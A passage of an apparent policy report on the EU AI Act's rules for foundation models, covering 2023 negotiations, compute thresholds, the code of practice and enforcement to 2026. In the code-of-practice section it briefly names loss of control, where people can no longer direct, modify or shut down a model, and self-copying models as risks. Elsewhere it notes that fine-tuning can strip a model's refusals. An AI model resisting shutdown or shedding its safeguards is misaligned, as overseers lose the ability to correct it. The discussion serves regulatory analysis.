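A simple example shows when it is cheaper to place a duty on the provider. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose 1,000 companies build high-risk products on the same model, and all need to know whether the model treats men and women differently. The provider can test this once for €400,000 and share the results. Each company then spends €5,000 testing its own product, for example with real job applications. The total is €400,000 + 1,000 × €5,000, or €5.4 million.

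If the provider has no duty to test, each company also has to examine the general model from the outside, without seeing the training data, which costs €25,000. Together with the test of its own product, each company pays €30,000, or €30 million in total for all 1,000. The provider's test costs €400,000 and saves each company €25,000, so it pays for itself once there are 16 companies. Even if the provider passes on the whole cost, each of the 1,000 customers pays only €400 for it.

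In practice, many companies would skip the €25,000 test or use another company's results. The exemption would then cost less than €30 million, but partly because some flaws would go unnoticed until they harmed an applicant.

The result changes when the risk depends mainly on how a company uses the model. Suppose the provider's results are so general that they save each company only €300 of work. The test then saves €300,000, which is less than it costs, and would pay for itself only if there were more than 1,300 downstream companies. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes has to test the summaries on such notes, whatever the provider has found about the model in general. Requiring OpenAI to test for every possible use would be expensive and would save the hospital very little work.

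The duty also costs more than it saves if the provider is small. If a start-up has ten customers, its €400,000 test saves them only €250,000. If the start-up stays out of the market instead, its potential customers have fewer suppliers to choose from and may pay higher prices. No estimate of compliance costs includes this loss. Zenner supported rules for the most capable models but warned that applying Article 28b to everyone would strengthen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which could afford to comply.

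*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from Bruegel, another Brussels think tank, reached a similar conclusion but argued against fully exempting small developers, because their models can also end up in high-risk products. It proposed that every provider should identify risks and test and document its model, with much less demanding tests for those whose models are not systemically important. A small firm with few customers can usually do less damage, and it has less money for compliance. The proposal answers most of the objection about start-ups, though someone still has to decide which models count as systemically important.

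### The forecasts and the record since 2023

The executives had predicted the effects of Parliament's version of the Act. The EU adopted milder duties for models, and these applied only from August 2025, so nobody can say whether the prediction would have come true. Companies and investors could still have reacted early to a law they knew was coming.

Investors continued to fund Mistral. The company raised €105 million in June 2023, the month of the letter, and €600 million a year later, when the final text of the Act was already known. In September 2025, a month after the duties for models began to apply, it announced another €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. This counts against the prediction that capital would leave European foundation models, at least for the company that had complained most loudly. The Act may still have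 done harm, since Mistral might have raised more without it. The funding isn't evidence that the Act helped, because many European customers and governments had other reasons to want an alternative to American suppliers.

Aleph Alpha's history looks more like what opponents of the rules had feared, because the company moved away from competing with the largest models and towards software that helps companies and public authorities use AI. In September 2024 its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was no longer enough as a business model. But he was describing a market in which much richer competitors offered similar models, and the duties for model providers would not take effect for almost another year. An exemption would not have given Aleph Alpha the money to keep up with OpenAI.

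Some products reached Europe late or not at all. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was about data protection law and the use of Facebook and Instagram posts for training. Apple held back AI features in 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and introduced most of them in Europe the following spring. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in the EU about two and a half months after its American launch in December 2024. The AI Act may have contributed to some delays, but all three companies made their decisions before its duties for models applied. Meta and Apple pointed to other laws, which an exemption for foundation models would have left in place.

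The productivity gap is even harder to connect to the Act. European productivity growth had been slower than American growth since the 1990s, long before anyone proposed a law on AI. The use of AI in European companies also kept growing. DigitalEurope put it at 8% in 2023 and Eurostat put it at 13.5% in 2024, though it might have grown faster without the Act.

Few compliance costs have been measured, and those mostly concern downstream products. One example is the price list of BSI (2025), a certification company that assesses high-risk systems. BSI charges €545 an hour for additional work on changes to a certificate, while the 2021 study by Renda and colleagues assumed €300 to €400 for outside reviewers and auditors. Inflation explains part of the difference, but the gap suggests that the study set its hourly rates too low.

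The old estimates are also still in use. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 employees, followed by up to €150,000 a year. The lower figure almost matches the top of the 2021 range. The €31 billion in the title is close to an estimate of more than €30 billion that CEPS called grossly exaggerated in 2021, because it applied the costs of high-risk systems to all AI investment. These numbers, too, are for companies that sell high-risk products.

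There is still no comparable record for foundation model providers, because the large developers don't separately report what they spend on complying with the Act. The supporters' forecast that an exemption would move cost and liability to smaller companies is also hard to check, because the EU never adopted the exemption.

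## Tiers in place of an exemption: how the largest models were singled out

The EU adopted two tiers of duties instead of exempting foundation models. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it and publish some information about it. Providers of the most capable models must also test them and reduce the risks they find. By late 2023 most supporters of binding rules could accept a structure like this. It was harder to agree on how to identify the most capable models, and opponents doubted that a law could do it sensibly.

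### The designs of October and November 2023

The Commission suggested "a two-tier compromise solution" at the talks of 2 and 3 October, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Developers of all foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and lawmakers would consider adding heavier duties, such as outside audits, for an upper tier.

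Later that month, Spain's presidency proposed three tiers, as described in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). All foundation models would have transparency duties. "Very capable" foundation models, which Spain wanted to identify by training compute, would have additional duties. A separate tier would cover general-purpose AI systems with many registered business or private users, so a modest model inside a very popular chatbot could still face extra duties.

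Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, recount that Parliament then gave up its plan for uniform rules for all foundation models. Under a Spanish draft of 5 November, providers of the most powerful models would have to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself, and its two lead negotiators drafted four criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. A later definition could draw on better science, but no model would fall into the upper tier until that definition was adopted.

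After France, Germany and Italy opposed any tiers, the Commission tried to combine their position with the tiered approach. Its text of 19 November kept an upper tier, defined at first by computing power, and adopted the three governments' proposal for model cards. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and relied on non-binding codes of practice. Kohn and van Neerven point out that it did not mention sanctions.

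Parliament's negotiators were open to a code of practice but wanted binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. At a meeting on 27 November, the presidency replied that it would not go beyond codes of practice, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The draft that the presidency sent to member states' ambassadors the next day went further than that reply. The Council of the EU circulated it on 28 November. A model would enter the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Its provider would have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The provider could show compliance through an approved code of practice or by other means,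 including "self- or co-regulatory instruments".

This draft would initially have singled out models almost entirely by their number of users, because no known model had reached its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates put the compute used to train GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

In its two-tier plan of 1 December, Stanford CRFM proposed moving a model into the upper tier once it had a demonstrated impact on society, and avoiding compute as a criterion if possible. Possible measures of impact included the number of paying customers, the number of high-risk products built on the model, and the number of people using those products. To make these numbers available, every maker of a high-risk product would declare which foundation models the product depends on. The Act would state only the principle, and a new AI Office would set the threshold and change it quickly when necessary.

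A model's impact measures exposure to harm better than compute does. A biased model harms job applicants only if employers use it for recruitment. But impact is only visible after release, when it is too late to decide whether the provider should release the model. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the first person to use it may do so. Stanford allowed for other measures if nobody could measure impact well enough by 2025 or 2026.

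### Why tiers and not an exemption

Supporters of tiers accepted one argument for exemption, that uniform rules could overwhelm small developers. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia quoted by Stanford CRFM, wrote that tiers would let "competitors to major AI companies" emerge "without onerous restrictions". The Mozilla Foundation went further, proposing that a small company or research non-profit with an advanced open-source model be able to apply for a waiver from some duties. A waiver would help an organisation that had a large model but little money, but it would not make the model safer.

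A compute threshold also tends to place duties on companies that can afford them, because a company that can pay for a very large training run can usually pay for tests too. These companies also have the access needed to run the tests, which their customers lack. Lawmakers can let the Commission change the threshold later without renegotiating the whole Act, which partly answers the complaint that rules about a technology become outdated.

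Bengio defended tiers on similar grounds. He conceded, in an email that Marcus paraphrases, that the specific criterion was imperfect and should be refined over time, but he thought a compromise with some criterion was far better than leaving foundation models uncovered.

An invented example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose ten models are on the market and three are dangerous enough to deserve serious testing. A crude criterion picks out two of those three, plus one harmless model that is tested unnecessarily. An exemption misses all three dangerous models. The criterion's failure to catch one of them is therefore no argument for an exemption, which would miss that model too.

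The comparison leaves out some drawbacks of tiers. Developers may change their models to stay under the threshold, and customers may assume that a model in the lower tier is safe. A poor criterion can also stay in the law for years because everyone is tired of negotiating. Bengio's argument therefore depends on his condition that lawmakers refine the criterion.

### Do compute and user numbers measure risk?

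Google made the most detailed case against thresholds in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a lobbying paper from October 2023. It describes two hypothetical models trained with the same number of operations. One is safer because its developer checks the data for bias, tests the model continuously and monitors it after release, while the other developer does none of this.

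That is correct, but a threshold for testing does not assume otherwise. A city inspects every building above a certain height because a fire there would be worse, not because it thinks tall buildings are badly built. In Google's example, both developers would have to test their models, which would add little work for the careful one and expose the careless one.

Google's other objection is harder to answer. Compute tracks capability only while the model's design, training method and data stay the same, and developers constantly improve all of them. The paper mentions Mistral 7B, a small model that performs surprisingly well. It also mentions distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one and picks up some of its abilities with much less compute. A compute threshold will miss some of these models, and more of them as methods improve.

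Google argued that a model with millions of users may do only trivial things, while one with a few users may advise decision-makers in critical sectors. People with bad intentions will also seek out a suitable model even if it is unpopular. User numbers affect how far an ordinary flaw spreads, which Google partly conceded, but they are a poor guide to the risk of misuse.

Google preferred tests of what a model can do, with the details left to voluntary codes. These tests would measure something closer to what lawmakers cared about, but Google acknowledged that they were not yet well established. The results come only after most of the training, and they depend on which tests the provider chooses and how much effort it puts into them. A company plans its compute months ahead, by contrast, and can count it fairly well.

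Some in industry later accepted this trade-off. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission, calls capability tests the best measure. But it supports compute "for now" as an imperfect proxy, because models quickly reach top scores on existing benchmarks and no standard approach to testing has emerged.

### Unequal treatment and unclear categories

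The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, objected mainly to unequal treatment. In a 2023 letter to the negotiators, *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, CCIA Europe argued that a small company can cause huge damage, while a large one has good reasons to be careful. It said thresholds would punish success and create a "glass ceiling" for European companies. It added that lawmakers had argued for 18 months over a similar threshold in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and that several member states still found that risky services had escaped it.

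If small companies can cause huge damage, that suggests they need duties too. CCIA instead wanted to regulate only uses, which would have left no developer, large or small, with duties for its models. The worry about a glass ceiling is more convincing, since a company planning a training run slightly above the threshold may decide to stop just below it. However, the duties apply to individual models, so crossing the threshold with one doesn't extend them to the company's smaller models, and by The Future Society's estimates compliance costs little compared with building a model this large. A company would rarely have good reason to build a worse model just to save that money, though it might do so to avoid supervision.

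The European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, issued its statement on 24 October together with Aleph Alpha and two other start-ups. They did not oppose tiers as such. They argued that compute has no correlation with capability except that a model "may be" large, that any fixed number would need constant updating, and that companies could easily get around it. The first claim goes too far, since even Google accepted that scale and capability go together, other things being equal. The statement also describes FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, but the threshold counts the total operations in training.

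They proposed instead to distinguish between open and closed models. A provider that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Providers of closed models would need outside testers before release and independent audits afterwards. Openness helps researchers find flaws, but it doesn't oblige anyone to look for them, and a provider can't recall a published model if someone finds a serious flaw.

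In the same statement, Aleph Alpha also proposed internal adversarial testing and extensive documentation for every foundation model, including open ones. Less than four weeks later, the German government joined France and Italy in rejecting binding duties, partly to protect companies like Aleph Alpha.

Google and the Forum both complained that the categories were unclear. Google could not tell how a foundation model that was not "very capable" differed from general-purpose AI, and feared that the tier for widely used systems would overlap with the rest of the Act. This was a fair criticism of the three-tier plan, and the negotiators had dropped the tier for widely used systems by December.

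### The agreement of December 2023

The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the question of foundation models within the first 22 hours. They agreed on the whole Act on 8 December, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*.

Their working text, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), shows what changed in the final days. The table compares it with the presidency's draft of 28 November and the final Act.

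| | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users | Enough for the upper tier | Removed as a separate test | One factor in designation |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All models | Upper tier only | Upper tier only |
| Adversarial testing | No explicit duty | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| Open-source models | Possible exemption, still under discussion | Exempt from most duties unless in the upper tier | Exempt from documentation duties unless in the upper tier |
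| Changing the threshold | Commission may | Commission may | Commission must, when necessary |

The lower compute threshold brought GPT-4 into the upper tier regardless of how many users it had. In the same round, the duty to evaluate a model was narrowed from all providers to those in the upper tier. A provider just below the threshold therefore had fewer duties than under the November draft, even though people usually describe the compromise as a victory for the stricter side.

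Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. It did prevail on the central issue, because the Act would contain binding rules for the models themselves. The Next Web's (2023) report on the deal quoted "additional binding obligations" for very powerful models, with codes of practice to fill in the details. Clifford Chance's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) likewise described a tiered system built around general-purpose AI models.

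Parliament had given up much of its Article 28b, including the registration of every foundation model and the duty to check all training data for bias. France, Germany and Italy failed to prevent tiers and binding rules, but the lower tier carried few obligations. The model cards they had proposed appear in a footnote to the compromise text, as a possible form of documentation that a recital could mention.

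### What Articles 51 to 55 require

The Council gave the Act its final approval in May 2024. Articles 53 and 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, contain most of the duties. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and with what results, and give it to the authorities on request;
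- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting authors who have opted out of having their works used;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Article 54 adds that a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

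For the software firm with the recruitment tool, this is an improvement on the 2021 draft. OpenAI has to tell the firm what kinds of data it trained the model on, where they came from and how it selected them. The firm still can't inspect the data. The law also protects trade secrets, so the description may not be enough to explain why the tool ranks women too low.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. The recital in the December text describes systemic risk broadly, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, as well as discrimination and disinformation.

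Providers can do all this testing themselves. The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 assessment, *The EU AI Act*, called the compute threshold imperfect but the best classification available. Its greater concern was that the duties could be outdated before they took effect, because the Act required no outside evaluation before release. On this point, the obsolescence argument applies even to a law that covers foundation models.

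### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

The compute threshold for the upper tier is legally only a presumption, though it is often described as the definition. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Technical tools and benchmarks can establish this, much as Google wanted. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has such capabilities.

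A company planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The second case matters more because developers allocate their computing resources in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, so the Commission can learn of a model before it exists.

When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, for instance because it performs far worse than the leading models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the company. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so the company can't use the procedure to delay them.

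To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission has to show that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII, the first of which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include the number of parameters, the data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. The annex also includes the November draft's criterion of 10,000 business users. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

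So the threshold mainly decides who bears the burden of proof. This answers much of the criticism that compute doesn't measure risk, because a wrong initial classification can be corrected in either direction. But dangerous small models are less likely to be reclassified, since their providers have every reason to stay quiet, whereas a company whose model is wrongly included will want to contest it.

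### The open-source exception

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify, the provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission reads these conditions strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires payment above a certain number of users. The provider can't charge for the model, though it may sell optional support. It may also forbid specific uses that seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

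The reasoning for the exception is that openness already supplies much of the transparency that the documentation would provide. Anyone can study an open model's architecture, but openness reveals less about the training data, so the public summary remains compulsory. The exception also leaves a gap, because the provider of a capable model below the threshold may have no duty to test it.

### Calculating a model's compute

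For the usual kind of language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

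A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

almost four times the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, came in versions of about these two sizes, so models from the same family can fall on different sides of the line.

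Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. The smaller model would cross it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger one would stay below it with fewer than about 4 trillion. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count in the formula.

### The guidelines of 2025

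The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many different tasks, but sets no numerical threshold for the lower tier. A recital in the December text had suggested that models with at least a billion parameters could qualify. Under guidelines the Commission published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

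The European Commission explains that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the formula, such a model would need a very large dataset of about 17 trillion tokens to reach that figure. The April 2025 draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. According to Freshfields, the higher threshold means that fewer models will qualify than companies had expected.

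This number is also only an indication. A model above 10^23 FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, while a smaller model with unusually broad abilities may be. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

They also clarify that a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its documentation then has to cover only the modification. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. If the software firm fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 past job applications of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. The limit for this model is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 500,000 times as much.

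This threshold protects small companies well, but like the others, it is based on the assumption that little compute means little change. The guidelines would not normally treat someone who uses little compute to fine-tune away a model's refusals as the provider of a new model, although the modified model could be much more dangerous than the original.

### The threshold in 2026

Lawmakers intended the upper tier for very few models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still described them as the work of "a handful of companies". By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute, had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The number has almost certainly grown since, but developers often keep their compute secret, so any outside count is approximate.

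This growth is the main argument for a higher threshold. The 2025 industry submission to the Commission proposed raising it to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a 2023 US executive order, on the grounds that the current threshold captured less capable models than lawmakers had intended. The argument is serious because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026.

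However, a model doesn't become less dangerous because somebody builds a better one. A model that could help a criminal write malware in 2023 can still do so. The Commission says the risk may fall if society adapts to more advanced models, for example by fixing the weaknesses they exploit. Whether to raise the threshold therefore depends partly on whether the upper tier is meant for the best models or for dangerous ones. The Act's definition suggests it is for the best, but most of the arguments for having the tier were about danger.

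Efficiency gains can keep a capable model below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek nevertheless reported results comparable to those of leading closed models. Such a model could have entered the upper tier only by designation, and with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP it would have fallen even further short of the presumption.

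Compute used after training weakens the threshold in another way. Many newer models work through a problem at length before they answer, which improves their results on difficult tasks. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs roughly 100 times as much compute. None of this counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which covers only training. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how long users let them run.

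Raising the threshold would deal with the models that no longer belong in the upper tier but not with the ones it misses. It could also have a surprising effect on open models. A model of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a qualifying open-source licence now has all the duties of the upper tier. At a threshold of 10^26 its provider would normally need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. (Llama itself might not benefit, since the industry submission counts the licence of Llama 4 among those too restrictive to qualify.)

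A better response might be to keep the compute threshold and rely more on the other tools. Providers of models that have fallen behind can already try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate efficient models below the threshold. Under *Recital 111*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, the Commission should supplement compute with benchmarks and choose thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk. By that standard, compute alone is now a weak measure, though it still gives early warning that a company is about to train a very large model. But case-by-case decisions require staff and expertise, and they give companies less certainty than a numerical threshold.

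Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but Parliament or the Council can block the change. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments to other parts of the Act, the threshold was still 10^25, as in December 2023.

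## The European rules in practice, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, set out the duties for the largest models in only a few lines. It did not specify how much testing was enough or what level of risk was unacceptable. It left such details to a code of practice, which independent experts, including Bengio, wrote between September 2024 and July 2025.

### Bengio's part in the code

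The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and invited companies, researchers, campaign groups and member states to comment. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts split into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the rules on safety and security. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applies those safety and security rules only to models with systemic risk.

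Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Marietje Schaake, who had signed two of the November 2023 letters with him, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. So two of the three people who led the work on safety had campaigned for binding rules. Companies had some reason to doubt their neutrality, but the chairs could not impose anything on their own. They published three drafts and revised each after comments, and providers had their own workshops. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, then had to judge the final text adequate, and companies could still choose not to sign it.

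### From a written framework to a release decision

The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments. CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The example of an invented developer about to release a new model shows how the commitments fit together.

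The developer first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For each of the main risks, the developer defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also estimates when its models will reach the next tier. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework.

The developer then identifies the risks. It always has to consider four of them:

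- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers;
- loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

Suppose the developer's second tier for cyberattacks begins where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer studies past attacks, tests the model, works out how an attacker might use it, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The model falls just short of the second tier. The chapter requires a safety margin because testers may have missed some of what the model can do. The developer should therefore probably treat it as a second-tier model.

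The provider may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment. For example, it could filter the model's answers or give access only to vetted users at first. It also has to protect the parameters from theft, at minimum by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. This security commitment no longer applies if anyone can already download a more capable model.

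By the time it releases a model, the developer gives the AI Office a report that justifies the decision. The report contains the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If no independent outside evaluator took part, the developer must explain why an exception applied. The developer normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

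After release, the developer monitors the model and gives outside evaluators free access to it, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. Once the developer learns that the model was involved in a serious incident, it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The executive who monitors the risks must not also be in charge of research or products.

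This is much more precise than the "appropriate" safety that Parliament demanded in Article 28b. The safety margin and the monitoring also partly address the objection that tests can't prove a model safe. But the developer defines the tiers itself and decides which risks are acceptable. It has to justify both to the AI Office, which can ask for more samples, but a company that sets lenient tiers can still comply more easily than one that sets strict ones.

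### Were mandatory duties becoming voluntary?

The third draft, published in March 2025, drew the sharpest political protest. It required providers to assess some risks but let them choose whether to consider others, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Later that month, members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act, among them Brando Benifei, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They complained that the draft presented mandatory duties as voluntary, and argued that a code can't narrow a law that Parliament and Council have adopted.

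The Act's wording gives them some support, since it defines systemic risk as including serious negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. But the same definition requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and discrimination often isn't. A small model can rank women too low for technical posts, and a statistical program like COMPAS can discriminate too. A harm that is just as likely with a modest model is hard to classify as a systemic risk.

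The final chapter falls somewhere in between. Signatories must look for risks to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security and society, and decide which of these are systemic for their model. They must draw on examples that include discrimination and harm to democratic processes, but only the four specified risks always count as systemic. A provider that finds no systemic risk of discrimination has no further duties on discrimination under this chapter. The chapter therefore does little for the applicants in the recruitment example, who have to rely mainly on the rules for high-risk uses.

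### The call for a two-year delay

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 45 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted to postpone both the rules for high-risk uses and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to apply a month later. The Commission refused on 4 July.

The companies repeated a warning from 2023 that complex rules would damage Europe's competitiveness. Airbus's chair had helped to organise the executives' letter of June that year. But the companies now argued mainly about timing. The code of practice, due in early May 2025, had still not appeared, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were also late. The companies said they could not prepare for rules whose details they did not know.

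The demand had also changed since 2023, when opponents wanted the law to regulate uses of AI but not models. In 2025, the companies wanted to delay both the rules for models and the use-based rules that France, Germany and Italy had defended.

The complaint about timing was fair for models, but it did not justify a two-year delay. The code came out on 10 July, about ten weeks late and only three weeks before the duties applied. But providers had known the text of the Act for a year, and the Commission could not fine them for another year.

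### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had argued in 2023 that the law should regulate only applications, also signed.

Mistral signed only weeks after asking for a delay. The two positions are consistent because signing is the easier way to comply once the duties apply. The European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. It also says the AI Office agreed to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith during the first year.

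Google signed the code with reservations, warning that parts of it could slow model releases in Europe, depart from EU copyright law or expose trade secrets.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter went too far. This is a surprising choice in light of 2023, when safety tests were at the centre of the dispute. But it fits Stanford CRFM's judgement that training data would be among the costlier things to disclose.

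Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second objection has some basis. For example, the code normally requires outside evaluators, and the Act does not. No Chinese developer of leading models, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list of signatories either. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and the Commission can fine them if they don't.

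### The timetable and the Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4 in the recruitment example, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

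In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The reasons stated in the Omnibus are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

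The companies that had asked for a two-year delay got 16 months for one group of high-risk systems and 12 for the other. The amendments did not delay or change the duties for model providers, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* also concludes that the Act's core requirements remain the same. The main argument for a delay was also weaker for models by then, because their code of practice had been available for a year.

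The Omnibus does affect some products that model providers sell. It gave companies that already offered systems for generating text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as artificial in machine-readable form. New bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material took effect the same day, and national authorities and the AI Office enforce them with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

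Because of the postponement, the software firm that builds the recruitment tool on a new model has no high-risk duties yet in late 2026, while the model's provider already has duties and faces fines. If the firm sells its tool to private employers before December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the high-risk rules may not apply to that tool at all. Tools for public authorities, like the city in the example, get no such permanent exception. The 2021 draft, by contrast, placed nearly all the duties on the firm and none on OpenAI.

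### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) date them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

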